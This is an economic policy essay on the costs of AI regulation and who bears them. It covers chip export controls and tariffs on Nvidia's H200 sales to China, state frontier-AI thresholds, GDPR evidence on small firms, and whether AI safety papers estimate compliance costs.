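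Over a year or two, the link between revenue and research spending is much weaker, because designing a chip costs about the same whether the company sells one million or two million. Nvidia's revenue in the quarter that ended in October 2026 was $115.8 billion, up $58.8 billion from a year earlier. Its operating expenses, which include research, rose by only $3.4 billion, or about 6 cents for each extra dollar of revenue. That was a boom year at one company, and companies may not cut spending the way they expand it. Still, these figures are a reason to doubt that each lost dollar of revenue would quickly reduce research spending by 17.7 cents.

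Changing the two assumptions gives very different answers:

| Share of chips sold elsewhere | Research cut per dollar of lost revenue | Research lost per year |
|---|---|---|
| None (ITIF) | 17.7 cents | $13.6 billion |
| Half | 17.7 cents | $6.8 billion |
| Half | 6 cents | $2.3 billion |
| All, at the same price | Any amount | Zero |

The last row leaves out how expected sales affect research. A company that sells every chip it makes today may still cut research on future chips if it expects a smaller market for them.

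### Selling chips during a shortage

IFP's study helps show which row of the table best fits AI chips. According to the study, whether selling an H200 to China leaves fewer chips for American buyers depends on whether Nvidia has already made the chip.

Nvidia had up to 950,000 H200s in stock in March 2026, worth about $25.7 billion at $27,000 each. American demand for new H200s looked weak. Nvidia's sales of H200s and the similar H100 fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025, as customers switched to newer chips. A ban on selling this stock to China could therefore cost Nvidia substantial revenue. However, some American customers might have bought the chips at the Chinese price, since the cost of renting an H200 rose from about $3.20 to $4.00 an hour during 2025. IFP recommends that BIS ask for private order and price data to find out whether they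 would have.

New production is different, because an H200 made for China uses scarce inputs that could go into a better chip for an American customer. Demand for the most advanced production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes almost all leading AI chips, was three times their capacity. The three big makers of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, had sold out for 2026. An H200 uses six stacks of this memory, while Nvidia's newer B200 uses eight of the same kind:

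100,000 H200s × 6 ÷ 8 = 75,000 B200s

Those 75,000 B200s have about 1.7 times the processing power of the 100,000 H200s. As long as the memory supply is fixed, a ban on making H200s for China costs Nvidia little, and American buyers gain more computing power than China loses.

Nvidia's choices fit this account. In March it reportedly moved capacity from H200s to its newest chips for American customers. After it stopped shipping to China in the autumn, it forecast revenue of $130 billion for the next quarter without any Chinese sales (Wraight, 2026, *Nvidia sales more than double to $115.8bn as Kress guides to $130bn*). That is about $14 billion more than the previous quarter, an increase six times what Nvidia had just earned from licensed sales to China. Revenue might have grown even more with those sales, but Nvidia can easily replace them because it has a waiting list.

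The shortage won't last forever, since two of the memory makers are building factories that should reach mass production in 2027 or later. Once supply can grow, Chinese orders would pay for extra capacity instead of taking chips from American buyers, and a ban would again reduce sales. The loss could be large, since Nvidia earned 20–25% of its revenue in China before the controls. ITIF's warning therefore doesn't describe AI chips well in 2026, but it could become more accurate. It already applies to some of the ordinary products ITIF counts, such as sensors, if buyers elsewhere aren't waiting for them.

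### What has happened to trade

The best evidence on trade flows comes from *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It covers monthly exports of 32 chip-related products from the United States and six other economies between January 2017 and August 2024. It compares exports of restricted products to China with exports of the same products to other countries, and with exports of unrestricted chip products to China, before and after four rounds of American controls.

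| Exports to China | Estimated change after the controls |
|---|---|
| American chips | −22% |
| American chipmaking equipment | No clear change |
| Equipment from the six other economies | +66% |
| Equipment from the EU alone | +139% |
| Equipment from Japan alone | +65% |
| Equipment from Taiwan alone | −38% |
| Chips from Taiwan alone | −26% |

The rise in equipment purchases from the six other economies was worth about $11.45 billion a year. This is a clear case of leakage, in which a rule in one country moves activity to another. The size of the effect is less certain. When Bonnet and colleagues allowed for changes in China's demand for broader groups of products, their estimate fell from 66% to about 37%. Chinese companies were also stockpiling before the Netherlands and Japan introduced their own equipment controls in 2023, so some of these purchases may have been made earlier than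 planned rather than in addition to what the companies would have bought anyway.

The fall in American chip exports is only weakly significant in statistical terms, although another method puts it at 36%. To compare the controls with an ordinary tax, Bonnet and colleagues divide the fall by a trade elasticity of 5, a common value for manufactured goods:

21.6% ÷ 5 ≈ 4.3%

By this measure, the controls reduced American chip exports about as much as a 4% export tax, or 7% with the larger estimate. These figures understate the controls' effect on AI chips. The trade categories combine AI chips with ordinary ones, so a near-total ban on a few products appears as a small fall in a large category. TSMC also makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, so many of Nvidia's lost sales probably appear in the figures for Taiwan.

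However, evidence from company accounts suggests that export controls can hurt American suppliers. Bonnet and colleagues summarize a 2026 Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper in which Crosignani and colleagues studied what happened after the US government put export controls on particular Chinese customers. American suppliers became more likely to drop those customers, and the suppliers' profits, market value and employment fell. The Chinese companies reorganized their supply chains. The American suppliers evidently couldn't replace every lost sale, so the waiting list for AI chips doesn't mean that the rest of the industry could easily find other buyers.

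A study by Anwar and colleagues, which Bonnet and colleagues also summarize, examined innovation directly and found less of it at American suppliers of the restricted products, and more at the restricted Chinese companies that had relied on American imports. That supports ITIF's claim about the direction of the effect, but not its figure of $14 billion.

China's own chip industry has grown. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports in *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* that Chinese companies supplied 10–15% of the country's chipmaking equipment before the controls tightened, 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025. Domestic production met about 30% of China's demand for chips of all kinds in 2025, far below the government's target of 70%. China has spent an estimated $150 billion of public money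 on the industry since 2014, so the controls can't be the only cause of this growth.

### Market share and computing power

CSIS and McGuire draw opposite lessons from China's response. CSIS argues that the controls gave Chinese buyers a reason to switch to domestic chips, after decades of government pressure had failed to make them switch. It cites a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that Chinese companies would supply 50% of China's AI chip market in 2026. McGuire thinks the controls are working, because China's total production is so small. He forecasts that even if Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, makes twice as many chips as most analysts expect, its output will have only 5% of the total computing power of Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

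Both forecasts could be right, because a market share can rise while the market shrinks. Suppose China adds 100 units of computing power a year before a control, and 40 afterward:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Imported | 90 | 20 |
| Made in China | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 40 |
| Chinese makers' share | 10% | 50% |

Domestic production has doubled and its market share is five times as large, but China has 60% less new computing power. Most of the rise in share comes from the loss of imports. If Huawei accounted for all Chinese production in 2026, and TrendForce's 50% referred to computing power, the two forecasts together would imply that China gets about 8% as much new computing power as Nvidia produces that year.

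Total computing power better measures what Chinese developers can train and run in the next few years. Market share matters more in the longer term, because sales pay for research, and customers who adapt their software to a domestic chip are more likely to buy the next one. CSIS's claim is mostly about the 2030s, and McGuire's about the years to 2028.

They also disagree about what holds Chinese chipmakers back. If Chinese chipmakers lack customers, a ban on American chips helps by sending them buyers. If they lack good equipment, they already sell everything they can make, and extra demand mostly raises their prices. McGuire gives good evidence for the second view. Huawei's plans showed that its next chip, due in 2026, would have less processing power than its best existing one, probably because its manufacturer could not get the machines to make a better one.

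That argument depends on the equipment controls as well as the chip controls. The surge in European and Japanese equipment sales is a bigger problem for McGuire's forecast than the rise in Chinese market share, at least if the machines can make advanced chips, but Bonnet and colleagues can't tell from trade data which machines China bought. Higher prices could also fund research into better equipment, and CSIS reports that a laboratory in Shenzhen has built an early version of the most advanced kind of chipmaking machine. McGuire's forecast also covers only Huawei, while CSIS counts at least nine Chinese AI chipmakers with more than 10,000 shipments or orders each.

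The two views lead to different advice on the H200. McGuire calculates that exporting three million of the chips to China in 2026 would have given it more computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. This is a strong reason to refuse for someone mainly worried about AI in that period. Someone more worried about a self-sufficient Chinese industry might accept the risk to keep Chinese developers using American chips. But Beijing has been encouraging companies to avoid American chips when they can, so American sales might not slow Chinese chipmakers much.

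### A tariff on imported chips

An export control pushes chips toward American buyers, while a tariff makes imported chips more expensive for them. In January 2026 the Trump administration put a 25% tariff on a narrow group of advanced chips and said that a broader one might follow. ITIF's *Economic Consequences of Section 232 Tariffs on Semiconductor Imports* (June 2026) estimates that a 25% tariff on all imported chips would lower economic growth by 0.19% in the first year, or about $170 per American.

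ITIF starts with the increase from the current average tariff of 2.4%, which is 22.6 percentage points. It cites research that puts the price elasticity of demand for computers, phones and similar products at 1.3. For its own calculation it uses a more cautious 1.15:

fall in purchases: 22.6% × 1.15 ≈ 26%

value of the fall: 26% × $48.1 billion of chip imports ≈ $12.5 billion

fall in the stock of computing equipment: $12.5 billion ÷ $396 billion ≈ 3.2%

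fall in growth: 3.2% × 0.06 ≈ 0.19%

The 0.06 comes from a study of how much a country's output falls when its stock of computers and communications equipment shrinks by 1%. Using the elasticity of 1.3 would raise the final result only to 0.21%, so the choice of elasticity hardly matters.

The $396 billion matters much more. ITIF calculated it as 22% of the equipment in American manufacturing alone, but the 0.06 applies to computing equipment across the whole economy, including banks, shops and data centers. Using such a small stock inflates the estimated loss. At $170 each, 342 million Americans would lose $58 billion in the first year, more than the value of all the chips the country imports. If the full stock were $2 trillion, the same formula would give a loss of about 0.04%, or $11 billion.

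ITIF also assumes that a tariff on chips raises the price of computers and phones by the full 22.6%. If chips make up a quarter of a computer's cost, passing on the whole tariff would raise its price by about 6%. But ITIF applies the 26% fall only to chip imports, not to the much larger spending on finished devices, so correcting this part of the estimate could raise or lower the total.

Another problem with the ten-year results is that the calculation treats imported chips as the only new equipment anyone buys. ITIF reports that the stock of equipment would shrink by 13.8% in the first year of the tariff. Subtracting 22.8% for ordinary wear and aging from the $396 billion stock, then adding the reduced chip imports, reproduces that number. The same calculation without a tariff gives a fall of 10.7%, so the tariff causes only about three percentage points of the decline.

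These mistakes don't make the tariff a good idea. The United States makes less than one in eight of the world's chips, and new factories take years to build, so most buyers would pay the higher price for years. Chips can account for more than half the cost of an AI data center, in which case a 22.6% rise in their price would add at least 11% to the total if suppliers passed it all on. A tariff on chips alone would also encourage companies to install them in servers abroad and import the servers. ITIF would prefer to extend the tax credit for building chip factories. The credit encourages domestic production without raising chip prices for AI developers, although taxpayers would pay for it.

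### The government's cut of Chinese sales

The 25% payment on H200 sales is economically an export tax, since it falls on goods leaving the country. President Trump called it a tariff, possibly because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. If it had applied to all $2.4 billion of Nvidia's licensed sales in the quarter that ended in October, the government would have received $600 million. That money would have been a transfer from Nvidia, its Chinese customers or both.

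On an H200 that sells for $27,000, the government gets $6,750 and Nvidia keeps $20,250. Nvidia's average gross margin is about 75%, which suggests that the chip costs roughly $6,750 to make, so selling an idle chip to China is still very profitable. But an American customer who pays $30,000 is worth almost $10,000 more to Nvidia. The tax therefore lets old stock go to China while discouraging new production for China during a shortage, which is close to the distinction IFP drew. It would no longer discourage that production if Chinese buyers were willing to pay $40,000, because Nvidia would then keep $30,000 from them too.

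A country whose companies dominate a market can sometimes gain from an export tax, because foreign buyers have few alternatives and pay part of it through higher prices. Nvidia already charges far more than its chips cost to make, so there may not be much left for the government to collect before buyers turn to Huawei or smugglers. At the elasticity of 5 that Bonnet and colleagues use, passing on the whole tax would raise the price by a third and cut sales by about three quarters. Demand for advanced chips is probably less sensitive to price, since they have fewer substitutes.

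To work as a security measure, the tax would have to match the harm that each sale does. The government has not published an estimate of that harm for an H200 in China, and the harm surely depends more on who uses the chip than on its price. A tax of $6,750 per H200 blocks worthwhile sales if the expected harm is $500, and permits sales that leave the United States worse off if it is $50,000. The tax also gives the government a financial interest in approving exports that it is supposed to judge on security grounds, since it gives up that revenue for every chip it refuses to let Nvidia sell.

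## Who ends up paying

Congress can decide who pays the auditors, but it can't control who ultimately bears the cost. Like the tax on Nvidia's Chinese sales, the $25 million that each developer pays in the audit example may fall partly on someone else. It is also a much heavier burden for some developers than for others.

### The same fee for every developer

$25 million is 0.125% of a year's sales for a developer with $20 billion in revenue, but 50% for one with $50 million. A company that small could still face the audit, because a start-up can train a very large model with investors' money before it has many customers. It would also have to keep paying its staff during the month's wait, perhaps with no other product to sell.

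Economists call the fee a fixed cost because it doesn't grow with sales. Fixed costs limit how many companies a market can support. In the invented market below, each company's profit shrinks as more companies join, as in a standard model of competition. All figures are in millions of dollars a year.

| Companies in the market | Each one's profit before fixed costs | After fixed costs of $100 million | After adding a $25 million audit |
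|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 140 | 40 | 15 |
| 11 | 117 | 17 | −8 |
| 12 | 100 | 0 | −25 |

Twelve companies can just survive without the audit, but only ten can with it. Each of those ten pays the fee and still earns $15 million a year more than before, because two competitors have gone. Their customers pay for this through higher prices.

An established company can therefore gain from a rule that raises its own costs. In *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, Doescher (2026) suspects that Anthropic wants regulation for this reason, and argues that the company can't afford for AI to stop being an "effective oligopoly" unless its own revenue keeps accelerating. This is an opinion columnist's view of the company's motive, and a self-interested company can still support a good rule.

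The details of a company's proposal are better evidence. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill Anthropic circulated in Congress would let outside evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects these evaluators to compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. A company that wanted to impose high costs on its rivals would be unlikely to write the rule that way. Hashim thinks the bill serves Anthropic's business interests, but mainly by making it hard for the government to block a model. Cheap audits would help small developers but might find fewer problems.

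### Where three states drew the line

Lawmakers can protect small developers by exempting them. According to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), California, New York and Illinois apply their strictest duties only to "large" frontier developers. All three states define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a large frontier developer as a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

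Because of the revenue test, no company would have to spend more than 5% of its revenue on the $25 million audit if one of these states required it.

New York's law originally included a $100 million threshold for the cost of the computing power used in training. It also covered distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate larger ones. An amendment removed both provisions and brought New York into line with California. The governor signed it in March 2026, according to *The new frontier* from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Shared definitions save money because a developer can prepare much of the paperwork once for all three states.

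The main remaining difference is that Illinois requires a yearly outside audit of large developers, starting in 2028. Until then, the three laws rely mostly on making companies publish their safety plans and report incidents. In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey calls this kind of transparency the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Transparency is also much cheaper for a company that has just come under the laws.

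Exempting small developers is risky, because a small company can build a dangerous model. Under a revenue threshold, a well-funded laboratory with no sales would escape the strictest duties however powerful its model was. A computing threshold has gaps too. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, pointed out in October that California's law would not cover the latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, although government tests had found them far easier to hijack than similar American ones. If a small developer's model is as dangerous as a large developer's, the government could pay for the audit instead of exempting the developer.

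A fixed number of operations also goes out of date. Critics said this of SB 1047, an earlier California bill with a 10²⁶ threshold, according to another Carnegie Endowment (2025) paper. Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model to exceed that number. *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (Center for Data Innovation, 2026) cites the research group Epoch AI, which expects about 30 notable models above the threshold by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The revenue test will keep many of these models' developers out of the strictest category.

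The Center for Data Innovation wants the federal government to define frontier models by what they can do. That would track the danger more closely than a definition based on computing operations, but developers would have to pay for tests just to learn whether the law applied to them. They can estimate the number of operations before training starts.

### Sacks's objection

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, thinks a lower threshold would hurt small companies. In October 2026 he wrote that Anthropic's draft bill, which sets a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). He repeated the objection on November 30. The leading models use about 10²⁷ operations, 100 times as many, and Sacks argues that large laboratories can absorb the costs of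 a rule more easily than smaller rivals (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026).

The arithmetic partly supports him. At O'Keefe and Frazier's 2023 price of roughly $100 million for 10²⁶ operations, a training run a tenth that size would have cost about $10 million, and it costs less today. An audit like the one in the example would cost at least two and a half times as much as the training. If testing and paperwork instead cost around $1 million, which is closer to the estimates for Europe's AI Act, they would add about a tenth to the training cost.

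"Most of Silicon Valley" is a forecast, though. Nagrath counts only 12 developers worldwide that have probably trained a model using more than 10²⁵ operations.

The objection also depends on whether computing power alone brings a company under the rule. Anthropic's proposal of June 2026 combined the 10²⁵ computing threshold with financial tests of $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. Sina's *Anthropic 万字长文* (2026), a Chinese account of the proposal, presents the computing and financial tests as alternatives, which would leave small developers exposed. If a company had to meet both the computing test and a financial one, hardly any start-ups would be covered, and most of Sacks's objection would no longer apply.

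### Staying just below the line

A threshold gives companies a reason to stop just short of it. Suppose a developer with $500 million in revenue keeps 30 cents of each extra dollar as profit. If one more dollar of sales triggers a $25 million audit, it needs another $83 million in revenue before it is back where it started:

$25 million ÷ 0.30 ≈ $83 million

Companies respond to regulatory thresholds. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) studied France, where many extra labor rules start at 50 employees, and found more than twice as many manufacturers with 49 employees as with 50.

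A fast-growing AI company probably won't hold back its sales for long to avoid an audit, since it may pass through the costly range within a few months. A limit on computing power is easier to avoid. A developer can plan a training run to finish just below 10²⁶ operations, distill a smaller model from a larger one, or have the model use more computing power on each answer after training. These methods may avoid the rule while keeping much of the capability and the danger.

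Lawmakers could remove the jump by charging in proportion to revenue. If the developers had $100 billion in revenue between them, a charge of 0.2% would raise the $200 million. The company with $20 billion would pay $40 million and the one with $50 million would pay $100,000. The largest companies would then subsidize their rivals' audits, which they might dislike, but no company would face a sudden bill because it had grown.

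### What Europe's privacy law did to small companies

There is no good evidence yet on how AI laws affect market entry, so people on both sides of the debate point to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR, the EU's main privacy law, took effect in May 2018 and requires companies to have a legal basis, such as consent, for using personal data.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps on Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Using a model of the market, the paper estimates that GDPR reduced consumer surplus from apps by about a third.

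Janssen and colleagues argue that losing many new apps can do harm even though most apps have few users, because nobody can tell in advance which ones will succeed. If one new app in a thousand becomes a hit, 100,000 fewer new apps means 100 fewer hits.

*The Cost of the GDPR for Apps* (2022) disputes why the apps disappeared. Google was removing apps from its store at the time as part of its own content moderation, so attributing all of the missing apps to the law probably overstates its effect. This criticism is serious because the study it criticizes has no comparison group of unaffected apps, and the estimated loss to users depends on the same numbers. The law may well have driven out many apps, but a third is better read as an upper estimate.

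Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg studied market concentration by tracking the outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics companies, that more than 27,000 leading websites used. In the week after the law took effect, websites' use of these suppliers for visitors from the EU fell by 15%. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, so a standard index of concentration rose by 17%, mainly to the benefit of Google and Facebook. Both overall changes had faded by the end of 2018, although the law's effect lasted among advertising suppliers.

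A third study, *Before and after GDPR* (2021), compares nearly two million Android apps from the British app store, some from before the law and some from after. Companies other than the app makers tracked users about as much after the law as before it. A few large companies still did most of the tracking, but the law didn't noticeably concentrate it further.

The result on app exits is weak evidence about the effects of California's frontier AI law. The privacy law applied to almost everyone who handled Europeans' data, including people making apps alone in their spare time, while the frontier law applies to a few companies that already spend heavily on training. California's rules on automated decisions, which cover about 5,000 businesses, are more comparable to the privacy law.

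The concentration result may carry over better to AI, because it came from customers' choices. Websites that worried about the law kept the suppliers they knew, and a hospital worried about an AI law might likewise buy from the most famous developer. A trusted audit could have the opposite effect by letting an unknown company prove that its model is safe.

### How much of the cost reaches customers

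Suppose a law makes every chatbot company verify the age of each subscriber, at a cost of $1 per subscriber per month. In a competitive market, the share that buyers bear depends on how strongly each side responds to price:

buyers' share = supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

The formula uses the demand elasticity without its minus sign. If there are 100 million subscriptions at $20 a month, the check costs $1 per subscription each month, the supply elasticity is 4 and the demand elasticity is 1, buyers bear 4 ÷ (4 + 1), or 80%, of the cost. The price rises to $20.80, and companies keep $19.80 after paying for the check. The price is 4% higher, so subscribers buy 4% fewer subscriptions. Companies keep 1% less on each one, so they offer 4% fewer. The number of subscriptions falls to 96 million.

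Whichever side of the market can more easily change how much it buys or sells bears less of the cost. If the law applied to only one company, its subscribers could switch to a rival. If its demand elasticity were 12, it could pass on only about a quarter of the cost. A chip shortage also makes it harder to pass costs on. Companies that are already selling all the computing power they have can't easily offer more or less, so their supply elasticity is low. If it were 0.25, with the original demand elasticity of 1, buyers would bear 20% of the cost.

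An audit fee is different because it doesn't depend on how many subscribers a company has. The table shows the monthly profit, in millions of dollars, of a hypothetical company that sets its own price and has no close rival. The company has 10 million subscribers at $20 a month, loses a million for each $1 increase in price, and spends $10 a month serving each one. The audit fee is rounded to $2 million a month.

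| Monthly price | No rule | Audit fee of $2 million a month | Check costing $1 per subscriber |
|---|---|---|---|
| $19.00 | 99 | 97 | 88 |
| $20.00 | **100** | **98** | 90 |
| $20.50 | 99.75 | 97.75 | **90.25** |
| $21.00 | 99 | 97 | 90 |

The audit fee lowers profit by the same amount at every price, so the best price is still $20 and shareholders bear the whole cost. The check makes each subscriber less profitable, so the company raises its price by 50 cents.

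At first, shareholders would therefore probably pay most of the $200 million in the audit example. Customers would start to pay later if the fee drove companies out or kept new ones from entering, as in the market that shrank from twelve companies to ten.

The $5 billion cost of the delay falls first on users, who cannot pass it on. It is probably spread very unevenly, since a minority in the survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues valued AI tools far more than everyone else did. Those people would probably lose the most from a delay to new models.

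### Workers

Customers usually pay for rules that protect workers from AI. Suppose insurers employ 10,000 claims clerks at $40,000 a year, and AI could do each clerk's work for $5,000. A law requiring a person to handle every claim would add $350 million a year to insurers' costs. Since this cost rises with the number of claims, policyholders would probably bear much of it.

The clerks would gain much less than $350 million, because most of them could find other work. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993) found that experienced workers in Pennsylvania who lost their jobs when their employers were in trouble were still earning about 25% less several years later. If the clerks' pay fell by the same share, they would lose a total of $100 million a year, and the law would cost $3.50 for every dollar of wages it protected.

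Economists therefore tend to prefer letting the insurers use AI and compensating the clerks out of the savings, which could leave both groups better off than under the law. But ordinary cost-benefit analysis requires only that the winners *could* compensate the losers. If nobody compensates the clerks, they lose $100 million regardless of the overall net benefit. Their losses could also be larger than in Pennsylvania if AI were replacing workers in many other offices at the same time.

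Anthropic's June 2026 proposals treat the two problems separately. *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* (Constantin, 2026) describes one framework that would let governments block dangerous models and another that would protect workers who lose their jobs. Separating them makes sense because a safety audit is a poor way to protect jobs. In the insurance example, a one-month delay would save the clerks about $8 million but cost insurers and their customers $29 million.

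### Poorer countries

The work of making AI safe for others harms some of the people who do it. In January 2023 *Time* magazine reported that OpenAI had used workers in Kenya, paid less than $2 an hour, to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that ChatGPT could learn to avoid such material. Some of the workers said the work had traumatized them. When their employer ended the contract early, they no longer had to read the descriptions, but many lost income they needed. A rule that requires more filtering would protect users and create more of these jobs. Adding standards for pay and counseling would help the workers who kept their jobs, but would also give developers a reason to move the work elsewhere or automate it.

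A rule aimed at someone else can also hurt people in poorer countries. Under the American chip rule of November 2026, an honest data center operator in Jakarta may wait longer for chips because other Indonesian buyers might pass theirs on to China.

Limits on publishing models would have a similar effect. Anyone can run a published model without paying its developer, which matters most to programmers and researchers who can't afford a subscription. If a government banned publication to keep a model away from terrorists, possible victims everywhere would be safer, but these programmers and researchers would lose more than customers who can pay for a closed model.

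Poorer countries have less freedom to write their own AI rules. If meeting a country's audit requirement costs $2 million, a developer will pay it to sell in Germany but may simply leave a market worth $1 million a year. A small country can avoid this by accepting another country's audits, but it then depends on foreign auditors, who may never have tested the model in its languages.

### Should a dollar count the same for everyone?

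A farmer who earns $2,000 a year can't offer much for a chatbot that gives medical advice, even if the nearest doctor is a day's journey away. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis measures gains by what people would pay, so it records a small benefit. Distributional weights correct for this by counting a dollar for more when it goes to a poorer person:

weight = (median income ÷ person's income)^ε

Here ε measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as income rises. At zero, a dollar counts the same whoever receives it. The 2023 version of Circular A-4 suggested 1.4. At 1.4, if the median household income is $80,000, a dollar counts as $2.64 for a household with an income of $40,000 and as 38 cents for one with $160,000.

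These weights can reverse a result. A rule that costs the richer households $100 million and brings the poorer ones $60 million in benefits has a net cost of $40 million without weights. With weights, the gain counts as $158 million and the cost as $38 million, for a net benefit of $120 million.

The case for weights is that a dollar matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. Leaving weights out gives more influence to the wishes of people with more money, so it isn't neutral either.

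The main objection to these weights is that other ways of helping poor people are cheaper. On the same weights, a rule that took $100 from a household on $160,000 and delivered only $15 to one on $40,000 would still pass. Taxing the first household and sending the money to the second would waste far less, so many economists would choose rules for their total benefits and leave redistribution to taxes and transfers. That is sound advice if Congress follows through, but an agency writing an AI rule cannot raise taxes itself and may have good reason to doubt that Congress will.

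Another difficulty is choosing ε. The poorer household's dollar counts as $2 if ε is 1 and as $4 if ε is 2. Analysts also have to avoid counting poverty twice. American agencies use the same value of a statistical life for everyone, although poorer people would pay less to reduce a risk, so safety benefits already include a kind of weight.

American guidance has mostly excluded distributional weights. In 1996 the White House budget office told analysts to describe who gained and who lost without judging whether the result was fair. The 2003 version of Circular A-4 also calls for a separate description of these effects. The 2023 version allowed weights, but it applied to proposed rules only from March 2024 and to most final rules only from January 2025, the month President Trump revoked it.

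In the audit example, the effect of weights depends on incomes that nobody has measured. Suppose the audits prevented only AI-enabled fraud, which cost Americans $893 million in 2025, and that the victims lived on half the median income. With weights, stopping all of the fraud would be worth about $2.4 billion. If AI users and the developers' shareholders had median incomes, the rule's cost would stay at $5.2 billion and exceed its benefit. If they earned twice the median, the cost would count as $2 billion, and the benefit would cover it if the rule stopped at least 84% of the fraud.

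Weights would matter even more if analysts used them worldwide. By the same formula, a dollar for the farmer earning $2,000 a year would count as about $175. The 2003 guidance focuses on people in the United States, so an American agency can leave the farmer out of its main total.

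## Why safety researchers often leave economic effects out

A researcher who knows how an AI model can fail may propose a rule to prevent the failure and say little about what the rule would cost. But O'Keefe and Frazier designed a rule around the cost of complying with it, and Shulman and Thornley applied a standard cost-benefit test to their measures. Government agencies also often issue large rules without quantifying both costs and benefits. Nobody seems to have counted how many AI safety proposals do the same, so the best check for now is to read a few of them closely.

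### What four papers say about cost

*Position* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) proposes that every developer of a frontier model publish a small "analog" of it, which outside researchers could use to find safety methods that also work on the large model. The paper puts the cost of training an analog with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) at $70,053, for 5,700 hours of chip time. Safety training, three years of hosting, and copying the large model's behavior into the analog bring the total to $92,759. That is about 0.1% of a frontier training budget, or 0.2% if staff cost the same amount again.

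Even the estimate of computing cost is probably too low. The rule calls for an analog between 0.5% and 5% of the large model's size, trained on identical data. The computing needed for training then rises roughly in proportion to model size, so the analog would need about 0.5–5% of the large model's computing, or $500,000 to $5 million on a $100 million budget. Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge this proportional relationship but expect savings from sharing data and training pipelines. Sharing them saves staff time, but the small model still has to process all the text.

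The paper also names two larger risks: an analog could reveal trade secrets, and customers might use it instead of the paid model. It suggests ways to limit both but doesn't estimate what either would cost. If a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue lost 1% of it to its own free analog, the loss would be $200 million a year, over 2,000 times the $92,759. Most of that would be a transfer to customers, but the developer would have less reason to invest in its next model. As evidence that the risk is small, Upadhyay and colleagues write that Meta reported no measurable loss of revenue from publishing its Llama models. But Meta makes most of its money from advertising, so it had much less to lose than a company that sells access to its models.

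Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes four institutions: national rules for frontier AI, an international inspection agency, an agreement on who may import advanced chips, and a joint AI project led by the United States. Belfield expects compliance with the national rules to cost a small fraction of what developers spend, but gives no figure alongside that claim. For paperwork and testing this is probably right, and The Future Society's estimate points the same way. But the plan could eventually require a regulator's approval before each large training run. If chips that cost $10 billion and last five years sat idle for a month while a developer waited, the delay would waste about $167 million:

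$10 billion ÷ 60 months ≈ $167 million

A developer could avoid most of this loss by applying early or using the chips for other work, so the loss depends on how the approval process works.

Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024), in another paper titled *Position*, do warn that badly designed registration, disclosure or approval rules could keep new companies out and favor large ones, though they don't estimate by how much. Their main concern is that governments ask for things nobody knows how to do. In 2024, for example, there was no way to verify whether a company was training a large model. Impossible requirements would matter to an economist too, because companies can spend a lot trying to meet them without making anything safer.

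*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) says the Commerce Department's abandoned reporting rule would essentially have asked about five companies to send one email every few months. This treats the work involved too casually. The department expected the rule to require 5,000 hours of work a year, or 250 hours per email if five companies each reported four times a year.

All four papers discuss cost, but they mostly don't estimate the costs of people's responses to a rule, such as customers switching to a free model or companies never entering the market. Those costs could easily be larger than the cost of the paperwork. Four papers are too few to show how common this omission is.

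### Few economists, as far as anyone can tell

An obvious explanation is that many safety researchers trained in technical fields rather than economics. Respondents to *Expert Survey* (2025), which asked AI experts about research priorities in reliability and security, came mostly from machine learning and computer science. This is weak evidence about the people who write policy proposals, since a survey on technical research tends to attract technical researchers.

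*Studying People to Study AI* (2026), a broader survey of AI safety and ethics researchers, can't settle the question because it listed "policy, law, economics" as a single research area. Its results therefore don't show how many respondents work on economics.

Hiring gives some indirect evidence. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) lists eight kinds of skill for governance work, based on about three years of posts on which people AI safety organizations need. The list includes knowledge of government, communication, and expertise in fields such as AI hardware. It does not name economics, although one item mentions understanding the net value of different policies. The paper projects that research fellowships, most of them technical, will produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026. Its guess for governance and policy fellowships is in the mid-hundreds a year, and this is the least certain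 part of the review.

Employers do want people for the kind of work that should include cost estimates. Sam Clarke talked to a small number of people hiring in AI governance for his 2023 piece, *Some talent needs in AI governance*, and all of their teams were interested in candidates who could develop policies. Siegmann (2023) noted in *Economics and AI Risk*, a research agenda for economists, that academic work on the governance and economics of AI development was often missing.

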